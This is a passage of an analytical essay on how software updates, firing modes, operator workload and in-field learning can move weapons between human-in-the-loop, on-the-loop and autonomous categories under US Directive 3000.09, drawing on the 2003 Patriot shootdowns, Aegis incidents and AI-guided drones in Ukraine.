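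Engineers also have some freedom in how they describe the states, because the directive does not set a level of detail. If they include the radio link, the munition has eight states, because each of the original four can occur with the link up or down. One of the eight, "attack unless vetoed, link down", is a state that the fielded munition could never enter before the update. Testers would have a new operating state to report under this description but not under the simpler one.

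### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dealt with lost radio links more directly. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack new targets by itself if communications failed. Senior officials could still approve a weapon that did this as an autonomous one, but the rule tied the semi-autonomous label to behaviour that testers could check by switching off a radio. The 2023 version omits the rule, possibly because the definitions already seemed to cover the case. They do cover a deliberate path like the one in the example.

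The testing rules also became more flexible. In 2012 any change to the system after initial operational testing required a regression test of the software, which looks for faults that a change has introduced. The test had to identify changes in the state transition matrix, and testers had to examine every new or revised state. The 2023 policy replaced the explicit reference to the matrix with "other relevant changes" and called for "appropriate and tailored" tests of new states, as directed by the operational test director. This is reasonable for a weapon that gets a small update every few weeks, but it leaves more to the attention and judgement of one office.

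The 2023 directive also changed the definition of target selection. The 2012 version defined it as the determination that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which could describe what the munition does when it proposes a vehicle as a target. On that reading, the software selects the target and the operator only confirms it. The rest of the directive counts against this reading, because it allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets and leave the selection to the operator. Even so, "identification" is a strange word to use in defining a term on which the whole classification depends.

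In other respects the 2023 version is stronger. It adds a list of substantial differences, an explicit rule that an autonomous modification of a non-autonomous weapon needs senior review, and a duty to monitor a weapon for changes that call for more testing. Its waiver clause is less strict, because it no longer states, as the 2012 clause did, that a waiver cannot remove the requirement for a legal review. However, a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not extend to it.

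### How machine learning fits in

According to the Congressional Research Service, any change to a weapon's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would require the weapon to be tested and evaluated again. This is an interpretation of the directive, which has rules for "AI capabilities" but never mentions machine learning.

The interpretation cannot be literally correct, because a munition changes its operating state every time it stops searching and proposes a target. The Congressional Research Service presumably means a new or revised state. But whether learning creates one depends on what engineers count as a state. If they count only the weapon's modes, the munition could learn to ignore half the vehicles it used to propose and still have the same states. If they include every internal software setting, each small adjustment creates a new state, and testers could never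 keep up.

Another passage supports much the same conclusion more firmly. It requires that, after initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" undergo appropriate testing, and retraining is plainly such a change.

A weapon that learns after fielding is harder to handle, because it changes without a new release for anyone to test. The directive doesn't settle whether the original tests are enough for such a weapon. A strict official might conclude that the Pentagon cannot field it at all, or can do so only if testers have already examined the full range of what it might learn. Another might treat the ability to learn as part of the original design and accept the first round of tests as sufficient.

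The drafters clearly expected frequent changes. Tests of weapons with AI must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. For weapons that need senior review, testers must also show before fielding that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. This safeguard is useful, but each quick correction is itself a change that needs testing, and urgency should not reduce that testing.

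### Monitoring after fielding

Many of these rules depend on monitoring weapons in the field. The services must provide for monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or operational environment require more testing. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that monitoring covers changes in the environment, data inputs and use.

The word "use" appears only in the rule for weapons under senior review. A service that tracks a semi-autonomous munition's software and surroundings but never records how long operators take to approve a target would still satisfy the general monitoring rule as written. The services must also review training and doctrine periodically, which could reveal bad habits, but only if the reviewers look at what crews do in practice. The monitoring is meant to prevent failures and unintended attacks. It could also help officials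 notice that a weapon no longer fits its class, but no official has an express duty to monitor for that.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each for its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

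This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and some projects were at an early stage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ. Some of the projects were not weapons but systems that processed surveillance or supported tactical decisions. The GAO compared the projects with the six Responsible AI tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, not with Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memo was not a formal instruction.

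The sample was also very small. The GAO looked at ten cases, whereas the Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The GAO cautioned that its sample could not show how widely the findings applied. Even if it had drawn the cases at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey shows that some officials responsible for AI projects could not say whether monitoring would happen, but it cannot establish how often the Pentagon fails to monitor its weapons.

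The GAO's findings about staff bear more directly on the directive, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026. The division that oversees the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

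The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach troops about AI. He said troops need to understand a system's limits and recognise when it may be wrong to leave a decision to a machine. Commanders also need this understanding to meet their duty, because they cannot keep a weapon within the terms of its approval if they don't know what it now does.

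On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. These safety reviews are separate from senior review. It makes sense to stop the services from duplicating each other's work while troops wait for protection, but officials now need to know about a material change before they can order a second review, which is one way they might have discovered the change.

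### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days to issue it, until September 3. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version was still the latest publicly available.

The Pentagon could have issued a new version of the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Congress should know if it did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The Pentagon must also send the committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons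 until the end of 2029. That report might omit a munition that has become autonomous but is still classified as semi-autonomous.

NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review of the directive to keep up with advances in AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, the memorandum also requires agencies to seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Proposals for the directive's new text already exist. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Yearly review would let officials fix wording such as "intended" and "substantially differ", but it covers the policy, not the weapons. Officials would still review a munition again years after approving it only if someone reported that it had changed.

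## Can a weapon change category when its software stays the same?

A weapon can change category while its software stays the same, most obviously when it is switched to a different mode. Air and missile defence weapons have offered more than one firing mode since the 1980s. The category can also change less visibly, when the mode stays the same but the operator gradually loses real influence over each shot. The US Army's Patriot missile system has changed in both ways, and its two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 led to inquiries into what the operators had actually decided.

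### What happens if nobody acts

Patriot fires guided missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to meet a friendly aircraft, whereas Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace.

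Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that most work in one of two modes. In manual mode an operator authorises each launch, and in automatic mode the system can detect targets and fire within limits people have set beforehand. Their catalogue includes the Phalanx gun and Aegis, the combat system that controls the radars and missiles on many US warships. A simple way to categorise each mode is to ask what the weapon does if a target appears and nobody acts.

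| Weapon and mode | If nobody acts | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | It holds fire | In the loop |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires | On the loop |
| Aegis, manual | It holds fire | In the loop |
| Aegis, automatic | It fires at targets that fit preset limits | On the loop |
| Phalanx, manual | It holds fire | In the loop |
| Phalanx, automatic | It fires at targets that fit preset limits | On the loop |

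Phalanx therefore has a human on the loop only in its automatic mode. National rules can also affect the category. Bode and Watts quote Lord Astor of Hever, who told the British Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even for systems such as Phalanx. If he meant that someone approves each target, a British Phalanx had a human in the loop, while an identical American gun in automatic mode had a human on the loop. But he may have meant only that someone authorises the gun to start, in which case the British gun also had a human on the loop.

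So a weapon like this has a set of possible categories rather than a single fixed one. Its mode narrows the possibilities but doesn't determine the category, because a human is on the loop only if they can stop the attack. According to Bode and Watts, several short-range systems in automatic mode reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. An operator who needs ten seconds to recognise that the target is friendly can't stop that attack in time and is effectively out of the loop. If the next target is slower or easier to identify, the same operator in the same mode may be back on the loop.

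The category therefore belongs to the single engagement. This is awkward for officials, who can approve a mode in advance but not an engagement.

The six-second figure calls for some caution because Bode and Watts relied partly on publicity from manufacturers, who have a reason to advertise their fastest times. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite.

### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army used Patriot against ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. On the night of 22 March, one crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

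The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types found worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

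The crew then checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could still send an encrypted IFF signal, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

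The operators had about one minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the term referred to this isolation, not to the automatic firing mode.

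The battery's mode is less clear. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. The British inquiry, however, describes a crew who decided to engage and then launched the missile. That fits semi-automatic mode better, because in automatic mode the crew would have had to decide whether to stop the shot. Bode and Watts also cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, "made the call". On this evidence, a person probably approved the attack, which would mean a human was in the loop.

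But that person could contribute very little. The crew saw the computer's conclusion on their display, and their one independent check seemed to confirm it. Their instructors had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of false alarms. The lieutenant would have had to disbelieve nearly all the available information to refuse, while a missile seemed to be approaching.

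Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It was the most useful thing the crew could have done, but their training discouraged it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures and rules of engagement. Those procedures put the crew formally in control but didn't give them a good way to discover the mistake.

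### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose to engage, but no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. This changed the human's role without changing the software or the mode.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired.

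There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the official summary said only that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, without detailing the violations.

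This engagement is hard to classify. Nothing could fire until the tactical director gave an order, as with a human in the loop, but the director mistook that order for a preparation, so it shouldn't count as approval of an attack. On Hawley's account, nobody had selected the F/A-18, or even knew for certain that the missile would meet it. The human was on the loop at most, since operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board later concluded that they had had enough evidence to do so, a conclusion Hawley dismisses as hindsight.

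The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

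The board thought that Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol and its crews' trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four errors would make up less than half a percent of the alarms. A crew could therefore be right to trust the software in one war and badly wrong to trust the same software in the next.

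### What supervision does to operators

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Over the next few years, engineers upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to direct each step. Crews then used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

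The software did change during these years, but the automatic mode had been there from the start. The Army's decisions about when to use it and whom to put at the console required no new code. Hawley warned about the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the Patriot crews, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Like drivers who supervise an automated car, Patriot operators struggle to stay alert and keep track of the wider situation. Hawley adds that they are slower to notice and respond when something goes wrong, and that with less practice they may lose the basic skills they need to take over.

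Even an alert operator may show automation bias, accepting the machine's advice too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with an identification task given to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make a crew more deferential to the machine. But the participants were members of the public who were in no danger during the task. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose.

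Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Bode and Watts note that the ship's instruments had correctly shown whether the airliner was climbing or descending, but the operators disregarded them. These operators had a real part in the decision and made it badly. The loop categories describe only the size of the human role, so they don't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

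Bode and Watts go further than Hawley, concluding that decades of added automation have left operators of air defences with minimal but impossibly complex jobs, so that in some situations human control has become meaningless. Their case studies support that claim about some situations, but can't show how often operators succeed. Bode and Watts chose weapons that had brought down the wrong aircraft, and when an operator stops a bad shot, there is no crash to investigate. Still, the Tornado case alone shows that a person at the console does not guarantee an independent judgement. Hawley says that air defences had long worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials treated "a warm body" at the control station as almost enough to meet it.

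### Three minutes or fifteen seconds

More decisions can also reduce an operator's part in each one. Suppose software proposes targets to one operator, who must approve each before the weapon can attack. The operator has three minutes for each proposal at 20 an hour, but only 15 seconds at 240 an hour. The human is in the loop in both cases, and the army could cause the increase simply by connecting more sensors or moving to a busier front.

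Fifteen seconds is only an average. If the proposals arrive at random, two or more will arrive in about 26% of 15-second intervals. The operator then has to rush or let a queue build up.

This looks like rubber-stamping, but the rate alone isn't proof. Fifteen seconds may be plenty to assess a ballistic missile high above any aircraft, while three minutes may be too short to assess a van in a crowded town. It also matters whether the operator was watching the target before the software proposed it, and what evidence they have besides the software's conclusion. The Tornado crew had about a minute, four times as long as the busier operator here, but the extra time didn't help because their only independent check had failed.

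The operator's approval rate doesn't settle the question either. If the software is right 99% of the time, 240 proposals contain 2.4 mistakes on average. A perfect operator would approve about 238 of them, and one who never looked at the screen would approve all 240. An auditor who saw only an approval rate of 99% or 100% would therefore learn very little about whether the operator was checking the proposals.

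A more informative test would be to plant known false targets in an exercise and count how many the operator refuses at each rate. If operators caught nine in ten at the slower rate but only three in ten at the faster one, they would have lost most of their value as a check. If they caught nine in ten at both, their approval would not be empty. The exercise should resemble the real job, including its boredom, because people who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

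Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control that help explain a bad result. Operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. An investigator would also want to know what happens when nobody answers a proposal, and how superiors treat operators who refuse many proposals.

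### Can training, staffing and rules restore the human's part?

A defender of the existing categories can reply that these are problems of management. An army can retrain crews who trust the machine too much, add operators when there are too many decisions, and tighten the rules of engagement when firing becomes too easy. Twelve operators sharing 240 proposals an hour, for example, would again have three minutes for each. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, partly supports this reply. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently and that their efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, although accidents remain possible.

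New rules had the fastest effect on Patriot. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This put a human in the loop almost at once, without new software or a new category. It is a counterexample to the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system.

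The Air Force's rule restored the human's role, but it also kept Patriot from doing much of what the Army had deployed it to do. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask the Air Force for permission to fire, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, according to Hawley. No Patriot fired again during the operation, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

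Training is harder to judge because the Army never fully tried it. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and it taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But according to Hawley, by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley also doubted that any amount of training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system. His is one insider's view from almost a decade ago, but he had led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance.

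Extra operators in the control station would have done little to protect the Tornado, because they would have seen the same symbol and the same failed IFF check. The crew needed information from outside the station, which required working communications.

Patriot's design also limits what a good crew can do. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, similarly argue that no amount of training can make up for confusing displays. They prefer "management by consent", in which the operator must agree before the machine acts, to "management by exception",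 in which the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. However, they make an exception for cases with almost no time to respond, which are the cases the Army wanted automatic mode for.

The same problems have appeared more recently with Aegis. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The sailors in its combat information centre had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025). *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

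The ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of 45 days, and its identification systems reportedly broke down about 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. After the shootdown, the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More practice with the carrier group would probably have helped the crew, but they also needed a reliable identification system.

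## How do updates and learning change what the operator decides?

Patriot had its automatic mode from the start, but engineers can also give a weapon new abilities after it is fielded. The fullest public record of this comes from the war in Ukraine. Both sides launch thousands of small attack drones, lose many of them to jamming and modify the next batch in response. Most of these changes help a drone reach a target that a person has picked. A few let software pick the target, sometimes in a drone that keeps its old name and airframe.

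### The last 500 metres

Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones steer by live video, and they often lose the signal shortly before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the usual remedy in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds a target on the video, selects it and marks it. "Target lock" software then follows the target to the end, even if the link fails.

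Much of this software comes in add-on modules. The TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. At 90 km/h, a drone covers 450 metres in 18 seconds. The operator still chooses the vehicle to attack, so the human stays in the loop, but software can now finish a flight that the operator used to steer all the way.

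The operator does lose some control, because the module lets an attack go ahead when jamming would often have spoiled it. If the link is down and a civilian walks up to the vehicle in those 18 seconds, nobody can call the attack off.

The evidence that these modules work comes mostly from people who sell them. Hubina (2025) reports in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* that The Fourth Law's chief executive said the TFL-1 had made drone strikes two to four times as effective. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary figures from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. A unit that already hit with half its drones couldn't improve fourfold, so a fourfold gain isn't possible for every unit. Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data.

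*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that another Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing drones with machine vision, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Following a vehicle that a person has marked is easier than recognising one, so this doesn't quite contradict The Fourth Law.

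The modules are no longer experimental, though their true hit rate is uncertain. By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were fitting them to tens of thousands of drones a month, according to DroneXL (2026). Ukrainian units could also order, through state procurement, a new drone with the TFL-1 and a 40 km range, only months after its makers had begun the project.

### When software finds the target first

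Target recognition goes further than target lock because the software looks for targets before the operator has marked anything. Someone quoted in Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda praises a system that spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it, although a person might not see it.

A person would miss it because a distant vehicle is so small in the picture. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide. At one kilometre, the picture covers two kilometres of ground, so a seven-metre vehicle is fewer than five pixels wide. A narrower lens would help, but an operator who approves the box at that distance is mostly trusting the software. An operator who waits until the drone is closer uses the box only to find where to look.

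An update can change how far the drone is from the target when the operator is prompted for approval, even if the approval button stays the same. Whether the operator still identifies the vehicle or only confirms the software's identification depends on that distance. The human is in the loop in both cases.

### Retraining and the tyres on the tanks

Recognition software also needs regular updates because the enemy tries to fool it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on tanks and the sensors stop recognising the tanks. Engineers might then have to retrain the software within hours, which can change what the operator has to do.

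In an invented example, an area contains ten disguised tanks and 200 farm vehicles, and engineers retrain a model to recognize tanks despite the disguise.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks boxed, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Farm vehicles boxed, out of 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of boxes that are correct | 67% | 47% |

The retrained model is much better at finding tanks, and the army would probably want it. But operators used to refuse one box in three and now have to refuse more than half. If nobody tells them about the change, they will approve attacks on tractors by following habits that were adequate last week.

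Neither side publishes how often it retrains its models. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that people still had to modify and train the models for new or complex environments. The Fourth Law advertises over-the-air updates for the TFL-1, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, so distributing a retrained model need not add much delay.

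The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates the cycle of gathering data, checking it, retraining a model and putting it back into service. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that one version is for tactical units in the field, and that the system accepts only data from the user's own aircraft. Mushtra-E is designed for continuous retraining, but that doesn't show how often any unit retrains a model. Kronshtadt has also promised drone swarms for years without any confirmed use in combat, so its marketing claims deserve some suspicion.

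### One drone, two kinds of targeting

The Russian Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. Its standard homing system works much like Ukrainian target lock. According to CSIS, an operator picks a target, and the drone then follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. The software can't tell a tank from a bus, so the operator has to identify the target.

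In May 2026 Russia apparently began test flights of Molniya drones that could find objects on their own. On July 6 one of them exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that human operators sent the drone towards the station and that software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

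*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that investigators found no antennas for remote control on the aircraft. They also read unencrypted data on the computer module, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the half-dozen drones in the group. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its confirmation covers only the hardware, and the account of what the software did comes from the Ukrainian investigators.

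By the test used here, it is less clear that the drone in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) was fully autonomous, though many people would accept that label. If the software could attack only the petrol station it hit, a person had chosen the target and the software chose where to hit it, which is closer to a missile aiming for a tank's engine than to a Harpy looking for any radar. If the drone would have dived on any propane tank it detected on the way, the human was out of the loop. The code that lists object types doesn't settle which was the case unless it also shows where the drone could attack them.

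The deaths seem to have come from a navigation error, since the drone never reached the object it had selected. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building. If the operators did choose the station, they decided to send explosives to a place where civilians buy fuel, and the drone's degree of autonomy doesn't make that decision any better.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had also recently tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. But Zhluktenko says that all the systems now deployed keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. These accounts may all be right if the autonomous attacks were trials, though it is hard to distinguish a trial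 from deployment when it kills soldiers.

### What the V2U evidence supports

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The wreckage contained a camera and a Jetson Orin, which can run recognition software. Calibre Defence wrote more cautiously that the drone could identify and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models had been trained well enough.

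V2U drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, and United24 Media reported that operators could use a Ukrainian SIM card to take manual control. According to CSIS, V2Us from October and November had no modem or other external communications. If the earlier drones picked their own targets while someone watched and could take over, removing the modem moved the human from on the loop to out of the loop. Russia probably removed it to make the drone immune to jamming of its control link.

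A missing modem doesn't prove that a drone chooses targets, because an older cruise missile can also fly to a fixed point without a radio. As evidence that the V2U chooses targets, CSIS relies on its reported recognition software, a network called YOLOv5, and on how the drones behaved. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones. But V2Us still seem to have carried modems at the time, so an operator might have redirected them, which would have looked the same from the ground.

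The claims about swarming are weaker still. The Institute for the Study of War describes a group of six unnamed drones that are very similar to the V2U. The drones' wings are different colours, which may help them recognise one another. CSIS offers a similar explanation for the V2U but says it cannot confirm it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* seems to contradict itself. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. To meet the standard in the first statement, a drone must plan its own route and work out how to achieve a goal. A drone needs much less than that to count as having its human out of the loop. For example, a crude drone that flies a fixed route and dives on the first thing resembling a lorry would qualify.

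The later V2Us very likely attack without any operator able to stop them, and they likely choose at least some of their targets. How often they choose correctly is unknown.

### Rewriting software between flights

Engineers can change software quickly when a person is ready to take over, as tests of the X-62A show. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, not a fielded weapon. In December 2022, AI pilots flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, one team could update its AI pilots using flight data and fly the new versions within hours.

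In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That averages nearly 4,800 lines per flight, although lines of code are a poor measure of how much an aircraft's behaviour has changed. For example, the invented munition described earlier changed class after the addition of one new path.

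Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, a record of no interventions would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 13% per flight. Pooling the flights also overstates the evidence, because the software kept changing. The last version incorporated all the earlier lessons but had flown very little.

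The agents learned on the ground, in simulators and from recorded flight data. People then loaded the new versions and decided when to fly them. This is retraining rather than in situ learning, even when it is done quickly.

### How a weapon could learn in use

To learn in the field, a weapon has to record what its sensors detected and how it responded. It also needs feedback, such as whether a shot hit or whether the operator accepted a proposed target. As in training, the software adjusts its settings to reduce its error, then uses the new settings for its next decision.

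For a drone that destroys itself on impact, most of these lessons would come too late. In situ learning makes more sense for reusable weapons, such as a defensive gun or a drone that drops bombs and returns. One-way drones could also send their data to a server that automatically updates the rest of the fleet. If no person checked the new model, this would have much the same effect as each drone learning for itself.

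A weapon that learns after fielding may gradually drift from the behaviour testers approved. Some drift is useful, for instance when snow covers the ground and earlier images of the terrain no longer help. But the weapon may also adapt to accidental patterns, or to decoys an enemy has placed to mislead it.

Forgetting is a related problem. If a very simple learner keeps a running average and gives each new example a weight of 1%, its original training counts for 0.99^*n* of the average after *n* examples, or about 5% after 300. Neural networks forget less evenly, but they can also lose old skills as they adjust to new data. A munition that spends a month over desert might get worse at recognising a school bus, though nobody intended that. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new ones, if the weapon has room to store them.

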